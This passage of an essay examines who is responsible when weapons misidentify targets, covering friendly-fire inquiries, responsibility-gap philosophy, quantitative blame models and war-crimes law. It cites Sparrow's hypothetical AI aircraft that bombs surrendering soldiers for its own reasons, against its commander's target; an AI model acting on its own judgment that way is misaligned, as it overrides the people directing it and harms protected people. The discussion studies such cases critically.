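The crews were surprised, but others in the armed forces already knew about many of the problems. The Defense Science Board wrote that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about automatic operation. An internal Army report, which Fort Bliss posted on its website by mistake, said that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion. According to Riggs, nobody passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs had watched a contractor's employee burst into a command post there shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy jet.

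These warnings make it difficult to call the shootdowns unforeseeable, but they don't establish who was responsible. The people who knew about the false tracks may have had no control over the software, and whoever controlled it may not have received every warning. The Defense Science Board wrote that such incidents involved complex chains of failures, often with "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes". Its full report is classified. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks more generally at how the way armed forces buy software can contribute to accidents. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and confusing interfaces are more likely to reach the field. Operators consulted earlier might have noticed, for example, that a "ready" order would cause a weapon to fire.

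The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley reports that the Army changed its training and added checks on decisions to fire, but that similar errors occurred in later tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not go as planned. In his view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

### The Vincennes and Lohatla

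On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *Meaning-less Human Control* discusses the case alongside the Patriot shootdowns in its chapter on human operators of air defence systems. As in those cases, the crew mistook an aircraft for a threat, but here the computer's data were largely right. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might, while the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing. Without those recordings, investigators might have blamed the sensors for the crew's misreading under stress. The captain decided to fire, and the Navy disciplined nobody.

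An anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, on 12 October 2007. Because the gun could be computer-controlled, early press reports suggested a software error, and people still cite the accident in arguments about killer robots. The official explanation, given the next year, was a mechanical failure in the gun. A gun that swings round and fires because a part has broken has not selected a target, so the accident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

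### Why learned systems are harder to investigate

The Patriot's errors were hard to reproduce. Riggs heard the manufacturer's trainer say he could not recreate the false tracks on the system for training. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce a learned recogniser's mistake, for instance if the log contains compressed video but the software used the raw sensor data. A replay may then show the munition correctly ignoring the truck. If the mistake depends on random sensor noise and occurs in one run out of two hundred, investigators need about 600 runs, each with fresh noise, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

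Investigators may reproduce an error and still misunderstand it. Engineers often use heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these methods produced much the same map after the network's weights had been randomised, so those maps could hardly explain what the network had learned. A written explanation from the system may also be plausible but unrelated to the cause of the error.

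Investigators get better evidence by making the truck cooler in the recording and running it again, because this changes the suspected cause and checks the result. To learn why the network came to rely on heat, they also need the training data. If specialists with all this material take six months to find the answer, it would be harsh to say that a commander should have foreseen the weapon's behaviour in an afternoon, though the developers' own fault reports may show that the developers had less excuse.

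Physical evidence can also be hard to recover. A loitering munition destroys itself when it works, so it must either send its log before impact, which jamming may prevent, or carry a recorder that survives the explosion. When several systems share information, they need accurate, synchronised clocks so that investigators can tell which one influenced the others. Suppose that three sensors each mistake an aircraft for a missile 1% of the time. All three will be wrong together once in a million cases if their errors are independent, but perhaps nearly once in a hundred if they share the same flaw.

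Armies have a real reason for secrecy, because publishing a weapon's blind spots helps an enemy exploit them. But they can use the same argument to hide negligence. A sensible compromise is to let independent investigators with security clearance see everything and publish the causes and the decisions about responsibility, without the details that would help an enemy.

### Inquiries and incidents in 2025 and 2026

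In December 2025 the US Navy published its investigation into the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which had shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea a year earlier. The crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. People, rather than an autonomous weapon, decided to fire, although the ship's automated combat system supplied much of the information.

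The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the cruiser USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a Navy F/A-18 to a lack of joint training, "forceful backup" on the cruiser and cohesion in the strike group. The fuller findings, described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, also include technical faults. The identification system and the data link had repeatedly failed, and the sailors on duty did not know the identification system was not working. A Navy official said the identification problem affected ships across the fleet. Someone who read only the summary would think the incident was mainly a failure of training and teamwork.

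The investigators also faulted the captain's decision to fire, calling it "neither responsible nor prudent" and preventable at multiple levels. But the Navy redacted the names and any punishments. One official told reporters that the Navy had taken "accountability actions" but felt no obligation to publish the results. People in the Navy may well have been held accountable for the shootdown, but outsiders cannot judge whether the consequences were fair. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* reports that none of the three jets lost on that deployment had been recovered, so outsiders cannot examine the aircraft either.

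Commentators can link an incident to autonomy before the weapon involved has been identified. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran. All six aviators survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" without specifying a weapon. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* soon linked it to the dangers of automated weapons. But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes later reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have fired all three missiles. If so, an investigation would start with the pilot rather than an automated ground system.

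On 4 December 2026 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The F-16's pilot survived, and the military's investigation has only begun. Nothing in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) suggests that an autonomous system was involved. Toropin also reports that the Pentagon will now call friendly fire "Incorrect Targeting". The new term is no more informative about the cause than the old one, since it could cover a pilot's misjudgement, a broken transponder or a software error.

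The evidence of autonomy is much stronger for a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises The New York Times' account of the Ukrainian investigation. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They carried cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The drone's computer was unencrypted, so experts could read its terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

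The investigators believe that an operator chose the petrol station and that the drone then chose a final target there, such as propane tanks. That would make the drone an autonomous weapon. But the case rests largely on the accounts of Ukrainian officials, who showed reporters wreckage from two similar drones. The article does not cover the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. A missing antenna shows that no operator was steering at the end, but the code is needed to show that the drone could choose a target itself.

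The drone's actual use may have differed from its expected use only in the last few metres. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) says the drone was aiming for the propane tanks but hit a wall and exploded before reaching them. Whoever sent it to a petrol station could expect people to be there, so the crash does little to excuse them. But the orders, the test results and the names of the developers are in Russia. The hardware is a weak lead. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia's computer is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets.

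On 28 February 2026, American missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and that, according to Bloomberg, the American targeting software Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and the role of AI remains unresolved. Even if Maven did recommend the school, it was advising people who choose targets, and the missiles did not select the school themselves.

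The headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is too simple, because the article also lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) says the basic problem was that the military had not updated its record of the site after the site changed. To assign responsibility, investigators would need the date of each image, the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, and the names of those who should have checked it.

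*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation of early American targeting AI in Somalia, should be read with the same caution. It found that civilian harm rose when the software came into use, and it found no evidence that the software reduced harm. The timing does not establish that the software caused the rise, and this software also advised people rather than firing weapons itself.

After the Minab strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The US military had not yet officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

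## Dividing moral responsibility among the people involved

Even a thorough investigation may not settle who is to blame. Suppose investigators looking into the herder's death find that everyone worked competently and nobody had reason to expect the munition to attack his truck. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether anyone is morally responsible in such a case.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

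The argument starts from the control principle, which holds that people are to blame only for what they could control. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, illustrate it with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is not to blame for the damage if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. In 2004 Andreas Matthias applied the principle to machines that learn:

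1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person had enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns changes its behaviour over time, in ways its makers and users cannot fully predict.
3. Some of its harmful actions are therefore beyond the control of everyone who designed, owned or used it.
4. It makes little sense to blame the machine.
5. So nobody is justly to blame for those actions.

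Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war in 2007. He imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has reasons for the bombing, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge.

Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers built a machine that learns and decides for itself, and he compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander sent the aircraft but did not control its decision. The machine caused the deaths, but Sparrow thinks that only something capable of suffering can be punished, and that only something punishable can be morally responsible. He adds a premise from just war theory, that fighting justly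 requires someone to be morally responsible for the deaths, and concludes that states should not develop or use such weapons.

The desert munition does not quite fit either version. If its developers froze its software before fielding, it no longer learns, so Matthias's second premise is not literally true of it. This does little to weaken the argument, because opacity or complexity can also make a system unpredictable. The difference from Sparrow's aircraft matters more. The munition killed the herder because it misidentified a truck as an armoured vehicle, not for reasons of its own. A human gunner who made the same mistake after taking all reasonable care would not deserve blame either, so the herder's death may be an accident, like the lost wheel.

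The responsibility gap is more troubling where a human in the machine's place would have been to blame. A gunner who fires without a second look is careless. If an army replaces the gunner with an autonomous munition, the munition may attack with just as little checking, but nobody is careless at the moment of firing.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in a survey summarised by Kneer and Christen, distinguish four kinds of responsibility gap. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot understand or explain what a system did, and a public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public agency. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design and use a system are not aware of their obligations or not motivated to meet them. If Matthias's argument is sound, it establishes only a culpability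 gap. The commander can still be required to explain her launch, and without that explanation nobody would know that she did nothing wrong.

### Replies to the argument

The most direct reply is that activating the weapon is a controlled choice. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car instead of halting. The result surprises the person who pressed the button, but that person still began the process the robots were carrying out. Calderonio thinks Sparrow's comparison with children fails for the people who use the machine, because children eventually act without their parents, while a machine needs a human to start every operation. A commander chooses whether to activate an autonomous weapon and can foresee that it might make errors.

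This places the commander in the causal chain, which Matthias did not deny. But if choosing to start a machine known to fail sometimes were enough for blame, the driver whose wheel came off would be to blame too. Calderonio concedes that holding the person who presses the button entirely responsible for unforeseeable behaviour "may be too much", and that the argument may narrow the gap without closing it. The argument is strongest against a commander who launches a weapon without any idea how often it errs, because she could have declined to launch it.

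The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) replies that responsibility is often collective. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the outcome.

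On this view, politicians and commanders are morally responsible for unjust harm if they deployed an autonomous weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller adds that institutions can close some gaps by creating roles with new duties. An army could, for example, appoint an officer to ground every munition of a type as soon as one behaves strangely. She would not be responsible for the herder's death, but if she then failed to ground the munitions, she would be responsible for the next death.

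The implications of this reply are less clear when the decision to deploy was good. Miller thinks a weapon's unpredictability can be tolerable if, for instance, it does not learn during a mission, its firepower and range are small, and no civilians are near. If a commander reasonably believed all this and a herder drove in anyway, it is hard to say why she deserves blame. A programmer who adjusted the software three years earlier probably does not share an end with the commander in the way that the analysts and the operator do. Miller would also prohibit weapons that no human can override after activation, so his account is mainly a defence of weapons with a human supervisor.

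Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that those who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon could accept moral responsibility in advance for its unpredictable effects as well as its intended ones, and hope that the bad effects never happen. They call this a "moral gambit". Anyone who accepts this responsibility has a strong reason to insist on more tests and tighter limits.

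But Taddeo and Blanchard consider the gambit permissible only for non-lethal weapons, so it does not help with the herder. Accepting responsibility beforehand can settle who must explain, apologise or pay, much as a guarantor agrees to repay a friend's loan, but it cannot make anyone guilty of a killing. Signing a form does not give the signatory the knowledge they lacked, and a lieutenant who signs under orders has hardly accepted responsibility freely.

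### What "in proportion" can mean

Often several people made mistakes, and responsibility has to be divided among them. Roff and Moyes wanted liability "apportioned equitably" but gave no formula. Suppose a tester saw the munition attack a truck at dusk and left it out of the report. The reviewing officer did not notice that the report had no information about trucks at dusk, the commander launched late in the day, and the operator had a few seconds to interpret a blurred picture. Which of them bears the most responsibility depends on the criterion used to compare them.

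| Measure | Question it answers | Who ranks highest here |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Whose conduct made a difference to the strike? | Several people equally |
| Knowledge | Who knew of the danger, or should have? | The tester |
| Power to prevent | Who could have stopped it most easily? | The commander, by not launching |
| Role | Whose job was it to make sure this did not happen? | The reviewing officer |

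These measures serve different purposes. Causal contribution shows who was involved. Knowledge and power to prevent matter most for blame, and both are needed. The commander could easily have cancelled the flight, but she had no reason to if the report showed no problems. Role determines who has to give an account, even if the account clears them. It is also the easiest measure to abuse, because an organisation can give a junior officer a duty on paper without the means to carry it out. Miller combines contribution and role when he suggests that punishment could vary with each person's contribution, and that commanders should, other things being equal, be liable to more punishment than their subordinates.

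### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give causal contribution a number. They call an action a cause of an outcome if the outcome depends on it, either as things stand or after some other facts have changed. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes needed before the action becomes decisive. The degree of responsibility is then

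1/(*k* + 1),

and an action that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others must switch before a single vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

The same calculation works for failed safeguards. Suppose the developers should have made the software reject trucks, and the operator should have stopped the attack if it did not, but both failed. If either had done their part, the herder would have lived. Each failure is therefore decisive without changing anything else, so *k* is 0 and both score 1.

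Now suppose that either failure would have been enough on its own. A mechanic loads an old software version that attacks trucks, and a planner adds trucks to the target list by mistake. Correcting the mechanic's error alone would not save the herder, because trucks would still be on the list. The software version makes a difference only after one other change, correcting the list, so *k* is 1 and the mechanic scores 1/2. The planner also scores 1/2, by the same reasoning.

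The scores add up to 2 in the first case, 1 in the second and 11/6 for the eleven voters. They are not shares of a fixed total, so a court could not divide a compensation bill by multiplying it by each score. This is reasonable, since two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. It is odder that the mechanic's score falls from 1 to 1/2 when a planner he has never met also makes a mistake, since he was just as careless either way. The score measures how much the outcome depended on him, not how badly he behaved.

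The result also depends on how much detail the model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. A model that records only who threw counts both as causes, each with a score of 1/2. A model that also records whose rock hit gives Billy 0 and Suzy either 1 or 1/2, depending on which imagined alternatives it allows. If two munitions dive on the same truck a second apart, investigators have to make similar choices before they can calculate the scores.

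*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, to assign shares of responsibility that add up to one. Suppose preventing a strike required the commander and either the operator or the tester to act, but all three did nothing. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for each of them, which does not reflect that only the commander was essential to preventing the strike.

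To find the Shapley value, one adds the three people to a group in every possible order and records whose addition first enables the group to prevent the strike. This is the commander in four of the six orders, and the operator and the tester in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. This division is closer to the ordinary meaning of "in proportion", but it still doesn't account for what anyone knew.

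### Degrees of blame

Chockler and Halpern bring in knowledge through a second measure, the degree of blame. It is the expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed before acting:

blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in situation *s*) × (probability the person gave to *s*).

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

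Suppose the commander knows that a truck will cross the search area. She gives probability *q* to the munition attacking such a truck, in which case her launch would have degree 1, and probability 1 − *q* to its ignoring the truck, in which case there is no death to be responsible for. Her degree of blame is

*q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*.

If she thought an attack had a 10% chance of happening, her blame is 0.1. If good test results had persuaded her that the chance was one in ten thousand, her blame is 0.0001. Her blame approaches zero as *q* does, but her degree of responsibility for the actual death remains 1. If everyone else who contributed was equally confident that an attack was unlikely, several people have full causal responsibility and almost no blame, which is a numerical version of Matthias's gap.

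One can also calculate blame from what a person should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who treats a patient with a drug that kills him because he has high blood pressure. The doctor did not know the drug was dangerous for such patients, so by his own beliefs his blame is zero. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and by that standard his blame is high. Likewise, if trials at dusk would have shown the munition attacking half of all trucks, developers who should have run those trials have a degree of blame of 0.5. The blame of a commander who had no way of learning this stays near zero. The main dispute is then over what each person should have known, which the formula does not determine.

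A low blame score does not always excuse the person who receives it. If the munition is known to attack one truck in two hundred, the commander's blame for a single encounter is 0.005, whether she was defending a hospital or merely trying out a new weapon. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of the score, and say that moral judgement needs both. Small risks also add up over many encounters. An army whose munitions encounter 2,000 trucks should expect about ten wrongful strikes at that rate, and whoever set the policy cannot excuse them by saying that each one was unlikely.

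### Measuring the operator's contribution

These measures treat each person's action as separate from the others, but an operator who works with software may simply repeat its recommendation. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, apply information theory to an autonomous weapon with a human operator to measure how much the operator adds.

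In their notation, *Y* is the machine's classification of an object as a target or not, *X* is the human's choice to engage or abort, and *Z* is what the whole system does. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 for something that always turns out the same way and 1 for the toss of a fair coin. *H(Z/Y)* is the uncertainty that remains about *Z* for someone who already knows *Y*. Human responsibility is the ratio

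*Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)*.

Suppose the software examines 100 vehicles and classifies 20 as targets. The operator attacks 18 of those 20, and also 2 of the other 80. She attacks 20% of all vehicles, so *H(Z)* is about 0.722 bits. Among the vehicles classified as targets she attacks 90%, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, and among the rest 2.5%, which leaves 0.169. The weighted average is

*H(Z/Y)* = 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.169 ≈ 0.229,

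so *Resp(Z)* is 0.229/0.722, or about 32%. Had she attacked exactly the 20 vehicles that the software picked, her responsibility would be 0, even though she gave every order herself.

Douer and Meyer then calculated what an ideally rational operator would do. The result depends heavily on detection sensitivity, written *d′*, which measures how well someone can tell targets from other objects. If the machine's *d′* is more than twice the human's, the human's responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. The human's responsibility rises if the operator and the designers disagree about how bad each kind of error is, for instance because the operator worries far more about hitting civilians. In one such case, the operator's share was under 10% when their decision thresholds were similar and 40–50% when the thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. The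 model gives the same result for an operator who must approve every attack as for one who can only veto them because it leaves out time, a serious omission for weapons whose operators have only seconds to act.

"Responsibility" is also a slightly misleading name for this ratio, which measures how independent the operator's choices are of the machine's, whatever their quality. An operator who ignored the screen and tossed a coin would score 100%, while one who carefully checked every vehicle and agreed with excellent software each time would score 0%. The remaining share belongs morally to developers, testers and commanders, not to the machine, and the model does not divide it among them.

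### Testing the model on people

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the model's predictions with the behaviour of 60 students. The students played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items, shown on screen as rectangles that were longer on average than the intact ones. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified each item. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half the students and difficult for the other half, and every student worked with both a weaker and a stronger system.

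| Student's own task | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Difficult | Stronger | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Stronger | 47% | 60% |

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the difficult task with two strong systems. One was set to the same priorities as the students, and their responsibility with it was 43%, again far above the predicted 12%. The other was set to put much more weight on avoiding missed defects, so it raised many false alarms. Students relied on it less, as the model predicted, and their responsibility was 85%, compared with a predicted 73%.

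Across the six conditions, predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. A correlation can be high even when some predictions are far off, as long as the values rise and fall together. The model was good at predicting when people would contribute more, but less accurate about how much they would contribute.

The largest error occurred when students with the difficult task overestimated their own ability and overrode the stronger system too often. Their combined detection sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better to follow the coloured square. Giving an operator more influence may thus make her more responsible for worse decisions. However, the participants were mostly engineering students judging rectangles for small rewards, and soldiers who believe that lives depend on their choice may behave differently.

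The students with the difficult task also felt less responsible when the system was stronger. They rated their contribution at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 with the weaker system. If soldiers react the same way, better weapons may leave their operators feeling less responsible.

### Judging a single decision

*Resp(Z)* is an average over many decisions, so it cannot tell investigators what an operator contributed to one particular strike. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the human's own observation. The other compares the expected value *U* of the chosen action with that of the best action available:

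*Rsnble* = *e*^*U*(chosen) / *e*^*U*(best).

A score of 1 means that the person could not have chosen better with the information available.

In a worked example, a system correctly classifies something as a "signal", but the human sees strong evidence that it is only noise and rejects the classification. An air defence operator, for example, might hold fire on a real missile because it looks like an airliner. The probability of a signal was 72% based on the system's classification alone and 1% based on the human's observation alone. A rational person who combined the two would arrive at 8%.

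Because 8% is much closer to 1% than to 72%, the operator contributed most of the information, about 79% by the measure Douer and Meyer use. They value a correct decision at 10 points, a false alarm at −10 and a missed signal at −20. Accepting the signal had an expected value of −8.4 and rejecting it had an expected value of 7.6, so rejecting it gets the maximum reasonableness score of 1. The operator had the larger part in a decision that ended badly, but did nothing wrong. An inquiry that looked only at the missed missile might well punish the operator.

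Somebody has to choose the points, however, and the scores depend on their scale because the formula is exponential. An action one point worse than the best scores 0.37. If the inquiry multiplies all the points by ten, the same action scores 0.00005, although nothing about the decision has changed. An inquiry could use the method to check whether a choice was clearly right or clearly wrong, but should not rely much on the scores in between.

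### How people actually assign blame

Formulas may matter less in practice than the reactions of officers, judges and the public. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that research has found the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. An autonomous weapon complicates this allocation because people may blame the machine.

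Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's example into an online experiment. They recruited 398 people and kept 307 after excluding some for reasons such as failing an attention check. Of those kept, 103 were in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Participants read that a General Smith sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory, but its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. For some participants the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and for others it was EMEX2, an AI system able to make its own decisions. Participants then rated on seven-point scales how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

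Participants judged the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or a machine carried it out. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.207), and the differences between countries were very small. But participants were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Philosophers on both sides of the debate should find this worrying, since hardly any of them think a machine deserves blame. Some earlier studies found that people judge AI systems less harshly than humans, while others found that people blame them as much or more, so the effect probably depends on the situation.

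The philosopher John Danaher argued that responsibility gaps will lead to "retribution gaps". People want to punish somebody when an agent causes harm, and if nobody deserves punishment, they may punish the wrong person or lose trust in the law. Kneer and Christen distinguish such honest mistakes from manipulation, as when a manufacturer encourages the public to blame the robot.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the desire for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people should take responsibility for their retributive intuitions, much as they might for their implicit biases. This seems right. The anger of the herder's family is not evidence against the commander, though it is a good reason to investigate, explain what happened and compensate them.

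### The moral crumple zone

Blame may also fall on whoever was nearest when something went wrong. Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Much of the attention after these accidents went to the operators' errors, although the design of the systems had helped to cause those errors.

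Douer and Meyer distinguish an operator's role responsibility, the duties others have given her, from her causal responsibility, her real influence on the outcome. The two can differ if she lacks the authority to act, cannot understand what the system is doing, or rarely changes the result by acting. An army that adds a human supervisor to satisfy a rule about human control may therefore expose that person to blame without giving her any control over the outcome.

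The operator in the earlier example was assigned the duty of preventing mistaken attacks, but her order to stop would have reached the munition four seconds too late. Pressing the button would not have prevented the strike, so her failure to press it was not a cause of the strike and her degree of responsibility is 0. If anyone is to blame, it is the people who gave her that duty and knew, or should have known, how long the signal took.

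Some operators, however, deserve the blame they receive. If an operator had thirty seconds, a clear picture of a bus and a working stop button, but was looking at her phone, she could have seen the bus and prevented the deaths. The developers may also be to blame for software that attacks buses, but that does not reduce her blame.

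## Criminal liability when the weapon surprised its users

An operator who looks at her phone while a munition dives on a bus deserves blame, but she has probably not committed a war crime. Under the main treaties, a war crime requires more than carelessness, and lawyers disagree about whether failing to stop an attack can count as carrying it out.

A war crime is a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a court can punish an individual. Two treaties define the crime of attacking civilians, in different words: Additional Protocol I, which also contains the duty to review weapons, and the Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under both, a prosecutor must prove that the accused attacked civilians in an armed conflict and had the required mental element. Under the Protocol, the prosecutor must also prove that the attack caused death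 or serious injury.

Claims about how courts would apply these rules to an autonomous weapon are largely predictions. In 2025, the legal scholar Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or other AI targeting system.

### The act and the causal link

The Geneva law professor Paola Gaeta (2024) argues in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* that whoever uses an autonomous weapon in an attack performs the act of attacking, even though the software selects the target and even if it selects the wrong one because of a malfunction. She therefore rejects a defence the commander's lawyer might raise, that the commander never attacked the herder because she launched the munition against tanks and the software chose his truck. The same is true of ordinary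 weapons. If a guided missile veers off course and hits a house, the soldier who fired it has still carried out an attack.

In support, Gaeta cites the ICC's Elements of Crimes, which breaks each crime into parts. For this crime, one part is that the perpetrator directed an attack, and another is that the object of the attack was civilians. She argues that listing these separately would make little sense if "directed" already meant "aimed at". On her reading, the launch is the act, and the fact that it struck civilians is a circumstance that may make the act criminal. The case against the commander then depends mainly on what the commander knew.

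A few theorists would say that the munition itself acted. On one such theory, a robot that moves its arm performs an act whether or not anyone willed the movement. This would be of little use to a prosecutor at the ICC, which can try only human beings.

*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2022) warns that opaque software may make it hard to connect an attack with the resulting deaths. The problem seems manageable when a munition flies into a truck, because the prosecutor has to show that the launch led to the explosion, not why the network misread the truck. It is more serious when several sensors and programs pass information to one another. The defence may also argue that an unforeseeable malfunction broke the causal chain. Bo expects courts to respond by asking what the user or developer could foresee,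 which would turn an argument about causation into another argument about expected use.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, and intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in that way. The commander meant to launch the munition, but she did not know that it would attack a civilian truck.

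Protocol I requires only that the attacker acted "wilfully". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, this includes someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also held that the word covers recklessness but not negligence. In 2003 the tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. Gaeta reads the judgment as requiring intent only for the attack itself. On this reading, it was enough that the attacker "should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. That phrase sounds closer to negligence than to recklessness, so the boundary between the two is less clear than the tribunal's general statements suggest.

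The difference between the treaties matters most in the middle of this scale, which takes the example of a commander sending the desert munition over a town:

| Mental element | What the commander thinks | Rome Statute | Protocol I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | She wants to kill the people on a bus | Enough | Enough |
| Indirect intent | She wants to destroy a tank but is practically certain that the munition will hit a bus | Enough | Enough |
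| *Dolus eventualis* | She foresees that it may well hit a bus and reconciles herself to this | Disputed | Enough, on the ICRC's reading |
| Recklessness | She knows of the danger, hopes for the best and takes an unjustifiable risk | Not enough, according to many scholars | Enough, on the tribunal's reading |
| Negligence | She never looked at the list of known failures | Not enough | Not enough |

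When a weapon surprises its user, she usually neither wanted the strike nor was certain it would happen. If she was also unaware of the danger, she is not guilty under any of these standards. If she knew that something could go wrong and launched anyway, whether she committed a war crime depends on whether recklessness is enough. A commander who knew about the buses but hoped none would come could be guilty under the Protocol but not before the ICC.

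Awareness of a risk can turn into practical certainty as the number of encounters grows. Suppose the munition attacks each bus it encounters with a probability of 50%, independently of the others. If the commander expects one bus, the probability of a wrongful strike is 50%. If she expects five, the probability of at least one wrongful strike is 97%, and with ten it is 99.9%. At that point she can hardly deny knowing what would happen in the ordinary course of events. A desert mission that meets ten trucks, with an error rate of one in two hundred, has only about a 5% chance of a wrongful strike.

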